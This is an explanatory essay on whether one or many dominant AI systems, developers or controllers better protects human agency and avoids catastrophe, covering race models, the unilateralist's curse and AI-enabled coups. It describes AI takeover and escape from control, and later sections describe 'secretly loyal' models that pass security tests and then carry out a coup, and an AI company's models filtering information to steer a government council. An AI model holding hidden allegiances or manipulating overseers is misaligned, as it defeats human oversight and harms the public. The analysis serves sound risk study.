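# Concentration of advanced AI, human agency and catastrophic risk

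## What is being counted, and what agency and catastrophe mean

Companies in several countries are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. Such a system, or a group of copies acting as one, might become able to shape world events despite opposition, which would make it a *dominant AI system*. People who expect dominant systems disagree about which feature of the resulting world matters most for avoiding disaster.

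Some writers ask how many dominant systems there will be. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this the polarity problem and tentatively conclude that several would be safer for humanity than one, while others who ask the same question think one would be safer. A different group asks whether people will still decide what happens to them. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), writes that "no one entity should be in charge", not even an AI of excellent character, because a model's personality cannot replace a democratic process. Barak also wants AI's power spread widely, but mainly so that people can go on governing themselves.

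Much of the disagreement is real, but some of it comes from people using the same terms to mean different things. "How many" can refer to at least four different things, and "catastrophe" to several more.

### Four things to count

The most obvious thing to count is the number of AI systems, but that number is hard to define. A company can run thousands of copies of one trained model at the same time, and a single product may combine several models. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) says it is unclear how to tell one AI system from another, but sets the problem aside because a takeover could proceed through either many systems or many threads of one. The problem is harder to set aside when arguing that having more AI systems makes people safer, because a million copies with the same goals and flaws may give no more protection than one. Wu (2022), in the student dissertation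 *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, addresses this by defining competition among AIs to require that they have different goals and that each holds only part of the power.

Developers, the organisations that train the models, are counted separately from systems. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, sorts its scenarios partly by whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. The number of developers does not determine the number of systems, because one developer can publish an open-weight model, meaning that anyone with the hardware can download its trained parameters, run it and change it, and thousands of variants may follow.

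A controller is the person, company or government whose instructions a system follows. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines concentration entirely in terms of controllers. Its extreme case is one in which AI lets a single actor or small group severely disempower most people, in a way that becomes entrenched and that nobody can meaningfully contest. The number of AI systems does not matter, so a government that did this with ten thousand separate models, all loyal to it, would qualify. A count of controllers can also mislead if the controllers are very similar to each other. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models futures with different numbers of powerholders and assumes that the powerholders differ as much as two randomly chosen people. The paper acknowledges that a small group that seized power, such as colleagues from one AI lab, would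 probably be much more alike than that.

The last group is the people with access to a model. Access is weaker than control, because a user can ask for things without having any say over what the model refuses or whom it finally obeys. Stead and Hobbs also distinguish access to models from access to hardware, and both from a share in the economic gains, since a developer could offer its AI to everybody and still keep almost all of those gains.

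Whether to call advanced AI concentrated depends on whether we count systems, developers, controllers or users. Suppose one company develops three systems, five governments jointly control them, and a hundred million users hold accounts. The governments count as five controllers, or as one if they always act together.

### Unipolar, multipolar and singleton

A *unipolar* world has one dominant AI system or controller, and a *multipolar* world has several. Writers use these terms to count either systems or controllers, often without saying which. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count superintelligences. In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum post, "unipolar" covers both an AI that breaks out and takes over and AI labs that a government has nationalised, in which case the government is the single controller. A habit of thinking in terms of a single AI also lies behind this usage. *The Future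 of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) traces that habit through the field: developers aim for one maximally powerful model, benchmarks score models one at a time, forecasters date the arrival of "the" first AGI (artificial general intelligence), and in most alignment research, humanity faces one other player.

*Singleton* is an older and broader term. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that everyone adopts and that enforces itself would qualify. A world government would not qualify if independent space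 colonies lay within reach of Earth. Bostrom adds that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain many agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

The number of AI systems therefore does not determine whether a singleton exists. A world republic would be a singleton even if it ran thousands of unrelated AIs. If two hostile governments relied on the same model, there could be one AI system but no singleton.

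The most feared route to a singleton is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world if it chose. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that the advantage depends on circumstances, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. An AI that killed most of humanity and perished in the attempt would have caused a catastrophe without holding a decisive advantage. Wu gives the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States had before the Soviet Union did, without gaining control of the world.

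How big must the lead be? Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model with two power-seeking AIs, the second of which starts its development some time after the first. Call that delay the lag time. The first AI attacks as soon as it can, and the second puts up a defence as soon as it can. The attack succeeds, and the outcome is unipolar, whenever

attack time < lag time + defence time.

The time each AI takes to develop appears on both sides and cancels out, so in this model a slow takeoff does not by itself make a multipolar world more likely. The condition also favours the attacker, who can win even when defending is quicker than attacking and the lag is only half the attack time. For example, if an attack takes ten days to prepare, a defence takes six, and the second AI starts five days late, the defence is ready on day eleven, one day after the attack. In one of the paper's illustrations,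 someone who expects a lag of months, and attacks and defences that take days, arrives at a probability of at least 92% for a unipolar outcome.

These inputs are illustrative, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that nobody can supply precise ones. The model also assumes that the AIs cannot bargain, that an attack on an undefended rival never fails, and that people build such AIs and find no way to disable them. It gives the number of surviving AIs but does not specify how much say people have in either outcome.

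### Whose agency, and agency over what

Human agency is people's ability to make choices that change what happens. *Individual agency* is a person's capacity to "willfully shape their future by taking action in their environment", in the words of *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of AI assistants. *Collective agency* works through institutions such as elections, courts and legislatures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes it as the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. On this account, people can keep collective agency without supervising every action, but they begin to lose it when they can no longer take back what they have delegated.

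A person can have one kind of agency without the other. Someone living in a tolerant autocracy may choose a career, a spouse and a city but have no influence on the government, while a voter in a working democracy may let an assistant make nearly every private decision. Experts tend to group the two together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, has one category for loss of human agency and autonomy, which ranges from people becoming "cognitively enfeebled" to humans handing key decisions to AI. One expert's scenario in the study combines a loss of individual agency with a concentration of controllers. In it, people delegate more and more to the same tools from the top two AI companies, so users think less well for themselves and the owners gain influence.

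Bales draws different distinctions. *Domination* is AI holding illegitimate power over people. *Incapacitation* is people losing the capacity to build a flourishing life. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity as a species losing its influence over where civilisation goes. A human dictator with an obedient AI fits this scheme awkwardly, because humanity is not disenfranchised in Bales's sense as long as some human is deciding. For Stead and Hobbs, such a dictator could be a clear case of extreme power concentration. So anyone who asks whether people will still decide also needs to ask which people. The first question matters most when it means people in general, since very few of those who care about human agency would be reassured to learn that one person still had it.

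Agency is also different from welfare, or how well people's lives go. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the AI research organisation Forethought, described to 80,000 Hours a future in which voters back whichever candidate offers the best material benefits and are content because they are getting rich, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. In that future, welfare rises but collective agency nearly vanishes. The opposite can also happen, because people who are free to decide may decide badly. In "Decentralised mayhem", one of the Centre for Future Generations scenarios, governments decline to restrict open-weight models, hackers strip the safeguards from a powerful one, and ransomware overwhelms shops and town governments.

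### What counts as a catastrophe

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, sets a low, concrete threshold for catastrophe. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a developer's most advanced model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The California State Assembly analysis of the bill specifies that the harm must arise from a single incident. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists a model evading its developer's control among the covered scenarios, but only where harm on that scale could follow. The definition therefore excludes a gradual loss of human influence that causes no such harm.

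The dispute over concentration concerns harm on the scale of mass death, lasting tyranny or human extinction. Definitions of harm at that scale differ in how they treat control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) limits "strict" loss of control to events that do maximum damage and that nobody can contain, above all extinction. It also quotes a looser definition that applies to a single system or several: "one or more" general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

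Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes, which may overlap: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which survivors cannot recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may be numerous and prosperous but have no influence over the long-term course of events and no realistic way to regain it. They then split the total probability. Write E for any of the three outcomes and C for a civilisation-scale disaster caused by AI:

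P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

The second term includes *gradual disempowerment*, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, without any AI seizing power. An analyst who looks only at disasters assumes, perhaps without noticing, that this term is zero. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that even heavy dependence on AI does not show that a loss is permanent. To show that, one must explain why people could not reverse it.

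The classic definition of existential risk, which Bales quotes from Bostrom's later work, refers to the destruction of the potential for "future desirable development". By that standard, whether the permanent loss of human agency is itself a catastrophe or a separate harm depends on what the new decision-makers do. If an AI would use the future well, people's loss of control need not destroy anything of value. Some readers of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took roughly this view. One thought disempowerment acceptable if a better and smarter system replaced human control, and another called it a problem but "not really an existential threat by itself". People who value self-government for its own sake reject the idea that losing it could destroy nothing of value. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that the classification involves value judgements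 about which forms of influence matter.

The definition of "catastrophe" can change which plan a person should prefer. Suppose that giving permanent control to one trustworthy AI carries a 2% risk of extinction, and keeping people in charge carries a 5% risk. Anyone who counts only extinction as a catastrophe should prefer the AI. Anyone who also counts the permanent loss of human agency would consider the AI plan almost certain to be catastrophic. Anyone who treats lost agency as a separate harm has to say how much extinction risk they would accept to avoid it. Better estimates of extinction risk alone would not resolve their disagreement.

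### Four possible worlds

The number of dominant AI systems and the extent of human agency are at least logically independent. There are four possible cases, because people could be in charge or not whether one system dominates or several do. "In charge" means that people in general, through their institutions, can change what the AI is for.

| | People in charge | People not in charge |
|---|---|---|
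| **One system** | A democratic world republic directs a single dominant AI, and elected representatives can change its goals. | A friendly superintelligent machine keeps order so discreetly that people hardly notice it. Nobody can overrule it. |
| **Many systems** | AI progress stalls. Cheap models from many makers run on phones and laptops, and people use them as tools. | Millions of AI agents run the economy. Nobody can follow what they do, and society depends on them too much to switch them off. |

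Both cases in the top row adapt Bostrom's examples of a singleton. His republic need not contain any AI, but it would still be a singleton if it had one. People disagree most sharply about the friendly machine, because its subjects might be safe and happy. Barak's objection to a benevolent AI dictator applies fully to it.

The stalled world is "A bright winter", another Centre for Future Generations scenario. A leading company's enormous training run brings only modest gains, investors leave, and doctors learn to cross-check what diagnostic AI recommends. This scenario is the weakest evidence of the four because it assumes that progress levels off by late 2026 and none of its systems is dominant, so people stay in charge partly because the AI is not very good. A world where many systems are *dominant* and people are still in charge is harder to illustrate. Barak hopes for one modelled on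 constitutional checks and balances, but doesn't describe in any detail how it would work.

Another expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* described the crowded world without human control, fearing unforeseen and unintended emergent behaviour among millions of autonomous agents. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's multipolar future may belong in the same cell, since people would be far from being in charge. They expect superintelligences to shape events "more or less exclusively", with humanity exerting influence much as a small state does inside a coalition. They prefer this to rule by a single AI with doubtful values.

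The number of AI systems and human agency are logically independent, but they may still be correlated, as height and weight are. If a lone dominant system nearly always left people powerless, the number of systems would be a good guide to human agency, and the two camps would have little practical disagreement left. Whether it is a good guide depends on facts about AI and institutions, including whether many systems act separately and whether a few systems can be made accountable to many people.

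## The view that one dominant system, or very few, is safest

People who want one dominant AI system, or very few, usually accept that a monopoly would be dangerous. They think the alternative is worse, because advanced AI may let anyone who controls it cause a catastrophe. Most of their arguments are about the number of controllers or developers, so these arguments support a single AI *system* only indirectly.

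### A veto over disastrous acts

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes humanity's not having drawn one yet to luck rather than care. Balls cannot be put back, because a technology cannot be un-invented.

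Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would discover the method too, and no government could confiscate all the world's glass and metal. Sooner or later an extortionist, a nihilist or someone merely curious would destroy a city, and others would do the same.

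Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly the present state of the world, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. "Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

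Bostrom argues for global governance mainly by elimination. Giving up technological research is not realistic, and delaying the most dangerous inventions only postpones the risk. Changing people's motives would do little against a weapon that is easy to make, because one willing person might be enough. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Secrecy, deterrence and control of materials each work against only some technologies. That leaves policing good enough to stop almost every attempt, and a global authority able to bind states.

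Bostrom illustrates how intense the policing might have to be by imagining that everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones monitored by an AI. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Such policing would not help against a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first, because states themselves would be tempted to use it, but a global authority could forbid them to. Bostrom mentions a race to build superintelligence as a possible real example of this problem, because the leader might have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing its lead to a more reckless competitor.

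Bostrom argues against waiting until the danger is clear. He points out that both superpowers accepted the danger of nuclear war throughout the Cold War, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Building a surveillance system or an international institution takes years, while a dangerous recipe could spread online within days.

*ASI existential risk*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), extends the argument to AI. It considers whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. Superintelligence might find such a recipe centuries before people otherwise would, and help people without much expertise to use it. Training one AI to refuse would not be enough, because somebody else could build an AI that complied. People who favour a single dominant AI add that something must be powerful enough to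 veto the worst acts, and that only a few entities could hold that much power at once without fighting.

Some critics doubt that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming more destructive, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that reasoning from very unlikely but extreme cases leads to bad policy. Nielsen considers the strongest reply to be that institutions adapt as smaller problems appear, as when governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Nielsen expects this to work in the short term but to fail if AI's capabilities grow faster than institutions can adapt. Even experts can miss a sudden change, as Admiral William Leahy did when he told President Truman that the atomic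 bomb would never go off.

The most serious objection is that the system meant to keep people safe may itself be the danger. Bostrom concedes that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology captured it, the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. A surveillance system intended only for emergencies would still be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for whoever seized it. Bostrom concludes that the vulnerable world hypothesis counts in favour of such a system, but not that the system would be worth having overall.

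As a safeguard, Bostrom suggests designing the system to work only when several independent parties consent. Shared control is compatible with the argument, which requires a veto that applies to everyone but doesn't require one party to hold it alone. The veto can also be narrow, since the argument concerns only acts that almost everybody rejects and potentially devastating disputes between states. A federation running many different AIs could provide such a veto. So could a dominant superpower, which Bostrom says would in theory be enough as far as the hypothesis is concerned. If the world is vulnerable, the argument therefore supports some kind of singleton, in the broad sense of a single highest decision-making agency, but it does not show that the singleton should be an AI or that one person should direct it.

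### More actors, more chances of one bad act

A disaster can happen without anyone intending harm. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general pattern, called the *unilateralist's curse*. Several people can each take an action that affects everybody, and each wants to take it only if it would do more good than harm. They estimate its value separately and make random errors. If the action is harmful, most of them may see this, but it goes ahead if even one is too optimistic. The group therefore acts too often, even though no individual is biased towards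 acting.

Let p be the chance that any one actor wrongly goes ahead, and n the number of actors. Each actor refrains with probability 1 − p. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each actor independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1% with one actor, 4.9% with five and 18.2% with twenty. It passes 50% at 69 actors. The paper's example uses an individual error rate of about 16%, so the chance reaches roughly 50% with only four actors.

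The formula also applies to malice, accidents and hidden flaws in an AI, as long as p is the chance that one actor causes the disaster. Supporters of a single dominant AI sometimes add that dividing power among people limits the harm a bad ruler can do, but a sufficiently powerful AI with terrible goals might destroy everything even if it had rivals. Each additional AI would then add another chance of disaster without making any disaster smaller.

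How much the risk grows with the number of actors depends heavily on whether their mistakes are independent. If twenty actors use the same model and always make the same mistakes, the chance that at least one of them errs remains 1%, the same as for a single actor. Correlated failures keep this probability low, but they also mean that the other nineteen can't be relied on to notice a mistake.

The formula also uses the same p for every actor. A monopolist with no rivals or critics may be more likely to err than any one of twenty actors who watch each other. In the example above, replacing the twenty actors with one is safer only if that one has less than an 18.2% chance of causing the disaster. The formula covers only acts that others cannot stop. If the other nineteen can block the twentieth, having more actors may reduce the risk.

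Bostrom and colleagues recommend a *principle of conformity* rather than a monopoly. Under this principle, well-meaning people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They can share information, follow existing laws or hold a majority vote. Even without communicating, each can demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, where a typical error in estimating an action's value is 1, each of two actors should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. American microbiologists showed that a group can hold back voluntarily. They paused research on recombinant DNA in 1974 until the Asilomar conference agreed on safety guidelines in 1975.

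These remedies work much better against honest mistakes than against malice, since somebody determined to go ahead will ignore the vote. National laws don't solve the problem if countries disagree, because the most permissive country decides whether the act can go ahead. The case for a central authority is therefore strongest for acts that one malicious or stubborn actor could carry out alone.

Preventing people from acting alone also has a drawback. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. A rule that stopped every unpopular initiative would have stopped him. The curse can also work in reverse. When each member of a group can block a proposal, as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can, good proposals fail too often.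 If the world needs to act quickly, having many vetoes may be as dangerous as having none.

### Rivals who cut corners on safety

The actors in the unilateralist's curse all want what is best for everybody, but developers also want to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI, in which a team can go faster by neglecting safety.

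Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the rival. Enmity ranges from 0, when the team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

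Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams are then in the same position, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected cost is ε/n, because the extra danger matters only if the team wins. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

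s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if that number is 1 or more. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, so it rises with the number of teams and their enmity. It falls as μ grows, because a team that is far behind in capability gains little by taking risks.

Teams choose differently if they know more. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If all capabilities are public, only the gap between the two best teams matters. The leader chooses a safety level equal to that gap divided by e, also capped at 1. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. When the top two teams are closely matched, both therefore take very few precautions.

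Setting μ to 2 gives the following chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the chance of disaster in every column, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. With μ at 10 and e at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

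The percentages depend on invented inputs and are not forecasts. The model's assumptions also favour monopoly. A lone team would have nobody to beat, so it would choose complete safety, which the model assumes is possible. A real monopolist could take every precaution it knew of and still build an AI with a flaw that nobody understood. So the model gives a reason to think rivalry adds danger, but it cannot show how dangerous a monopoly would be.

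A newer economic model also finds that fewer developers are safer. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected payoff for them. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that this is because a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources raises the danger when there are more firms than the critical number, but can lower it when there are fewer, if they spend enough of the extra money on safety.

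Later work weakens the finding that public information makes races more dangerous. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, point out that in the original model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Real research involves more luck. When they let the lower-scoring team sometimes win, public information is often safer than private information, because teams that are far apart can see this and stop cutting corners. Public information is more dangerous only when tiny leads are nearly decisive. They also allow the loser's AI to cause harm, which the original model rules out. This makes the race more dangerous, partly because each side relies on the other's precautions, and is a point in favour of fewer developers.

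*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and brought a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. An analysis that was not planned in advance found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their rival had done so and when they were behind. This fits the idea that rivalry drives risk-taking, but it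 is weak evidence for having fewer developers, because every race had two players and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

The best reply to the race argument is that rivals can slow down without becoming a monopoly. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, or reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. In the table, halving enmity among five teams that know nothing about capabilities cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible promise by one firm to go slowly can lead its competitors to slow down too. A cautious public project can also help, even though it adds a competitor. Promises to go slowly are hard to make credible when a firm can secretly break them, so their value depends on whether outsiders can check that they are kept.

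Trying to become the only developer may also create the race that a monopoly is supposed to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that a country should race whatever its rival does, partly because racing makes the rival more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed intolerable. Racing would also make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. These objections apply only to winning a monopoly by racing, since a merger or a joint international project could reduce the number of developers without a race.

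### Whether secure power makes its holder less ruthless

This leaves open what the winner would be like. One argument from 2026 is that secure power would make its holder less ruthless, and that most people overlook this advantage of extreme concentration of control over superintelligence. The argument depends on the AI doing what its controller wants.

The argument begins with why past rulers did so much harm. Many risked death for themselves and their families if they lost power. They needed their subjects' labour and loyalty, and they often wanted other people's land. They received poor information because advisers had good reasons to flatter them. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that production suffered for years.

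A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would not have these problems. Nobody could overthrow the ruler, machines could do all the work, and reliable advice would always be available. Making everybody rich would cost the ruler almost nothing, so even mild concern for other people would be enough. According to the argument, most people wish others more good than harm, and decades or centuries without threats would make them kinder. Several rulers with rival AIs would still fear each other and have the same reasons to be ruthless as past rulers.

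This argument is a serious challenge to the saying that power corrupts, because much of the historical evidence for that saying comes from rulers who were afraid of losing power. But nobody has ever held power this secure, so there is no direct evidence for the argument. Even its proponent guesses that there is a 1% to 10% chance of a truly horrible outcome, depending on who gains control, and would prefer to slow AI development if that were possible.

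If competition for power makes people worse, whoever wins the largest such competition in history, for control of the dominant AI, may be among the worst people to trust with it. That person might improve later, but could do enormous damage first or order the AI to prevent any change of course. An obedient AI would also flatter its ruler if told to. Even a kind ruler could make a lasting moral mistake, for example about whether AIs can suffer, and nobody else would have the power to correct it.

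A small group that had to agree would avoid some of these dangers. Suppose that each of five people has an independent 5% chance of being vicious. The chance that at least one is vicious is about 23%, so five people who could each wreck the world alone would be much more dangerous than one. But if drastic acts needed the consent of three, the chance that enough members were vicious to approve one would be about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single ruler.

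## The view that centralisation causes catastrophe

Opponents of centralisation think the danger comes from a monopoly on advanced AI, or from the attempt to win one, whereas supporters of a single dominant system think it comes from the other contenders. Some opponents fear that a few people will use AI to take power. Others worry about a flaw in a system that everybody depends on, a war to stop a rival from winning, or a mistake that lasts for centuries because nobody is left who can correct it. These are separate worries, so a good answer to one may not address the others.

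### Taking power without supporters

Every ruler so far has needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to produce something to tax, and any of these people can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that this dependence spreads power through a society, even under a dictator, and that advanced AI could end it. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at the skills that matter most for seizing power, including weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence.

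Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration* (2025) that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Whoever runs something that large has to convince many people that it is good, or at least acceptable, but they would not have to convince an AI workforce built to obey.

Davidson and colleagues call AI *singularly loyal* if it obeys one person or a small group. Such AI would be most dangerous in the armed forces. A head of state could push for military AI that follows presidential orders even when they are illegal, and a government that feared a foreign rival could deploy military AI before anyone had built proper safeguards. After a coup, strikes and civil disobedience would be much less effective, because AI could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could even replace the people who had helped with the coup.

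AI might also be *secretly loyal*. The head of an AI company who had already replaced most of the staff with obedient AI could order it to give the next generation of models a hidden allegiance, without any other human knowing. Those models would then help design their successors. Military robots with such an allegiance could pass every security test and carry out a coup after the army had deployed them.

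A small group with sole access to the best AI may not need an army at first. Officials or company leaders could use its superhuman strategy, persuasion and hacking to gradually add to their power until a coup became possible. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but Hadshar notes that elsewhere a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading the other forces not to intervene. A group backed by AI might therefore not have to defeat a whole army.

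Power could also concentrate without a coup. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who work, pay taxes and sometimes rebel. That reason would weaken if AI companies provided most of the revenue. Hadshar also imagines a company called Apex whose executives end up steering the country without dismissing the legislature. Apex holds only three of the nine seats on a government council overseeing American AI, but its models draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and select the information that reaches the other members. When the president proposes blocking an Apex merger, the council's models forecast economic collapse and the proposal fails.

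Someone who took over one country would still not control the world, since no government today makes all the important decisions. In a shorter LessWrong post, also called *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize whichever country led in AI, probably the United States, and expand from there. The post also compares this danger with an AI takeover. In both, people build superhuman AI that seizes power, and the only difference is whether it does so for itself or for a small group. Making AI reliably obedient would therefore protect people only against an AI takeover. It could make a coup easier, because the people attempting one need AI that follows their orders.

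A power grab would face several obstacles. Armies may insist on keeping people in command, and AI progress may be gradual enough for rivals to catch up. Hadshar expects people who are powerful today to "fight tooth and nail" to stay that way, and almost all of them would lose from somebody else's power grab. Having more AI developers does not remove the danger, because each developer has leaders who might be tempted, so ten companies offer more opportunities for a secret loyalty than one. But rivals also mean that somebody outside the company has AI good enough to detect or resist the plot.

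Davidson and colleagues mostly propose ways to divide control. They recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several institutions. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. In an interview with Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar favoured giving several branches of government access to the best AI. Only the advice about buying from several providers requires more than one developer. The argument about coups is therefore a strong objection to a single controller, but a weaker one to a single AI project that answers to many people.

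### Who might do it, and how likely it is

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend.

Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the head of a democratic government joining forces with a leading AI company. The routes in which company leaders act without a head of government add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

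These figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a large guess into smaller ones can expose inconsistencies, but it can't make up for missing evidence. nonplus gives wide ranges. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total because readers can debate the reasoning behind it. Somebody who thinks governments would be too slow or too dependent on AI companies to intervene should put the companies' share well above 8%.

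The 23% estimate is also conditional on two assumptions. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance that both would hold would multiply 0.4 by 0.23 to get about 9%, then add the probability of a few people taking control in other circumstances. The estimate leaves out futures in which AI escapes everybody's control, which many supporters of a monopoly consider the main danger.

Guarding against the two leading routes can require opposing policies. Fear of an autocracy is a common reason for wanting democracies to stay ahead, perhaps by merging a country's AI companies into one national project. But such a merger would bring together a head of government and the leading developer, which is how the other route begins. A democracy that centralised its AI to keep ahead of a dictatorship would need unusually good safeguards against its own leaders.

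The argument that secure rulers have little reason to be cruel implies that rule by fewer than 25 people might turn out well. Davidson and colleagues are much more pessimistic, and suggest in their post that one person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI doing so.

### One flaw that reaches everybody

A monopoly could also end in disaster without anybody plotting it. If hospitals, power grids, banks and armies all relied on the same AI, one hidden flaw could affect all of them. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* calls this a single point of failure, and adds that such a valuable system would attract thieves and extortionists. A thief who stole the only leading model would immediately have AI as good as the defenders'. A secret loyalty is a similar flaw that someone plants deliberately, and it could affect a whole AI workforce because all of it may descend from a few compromised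 systems.

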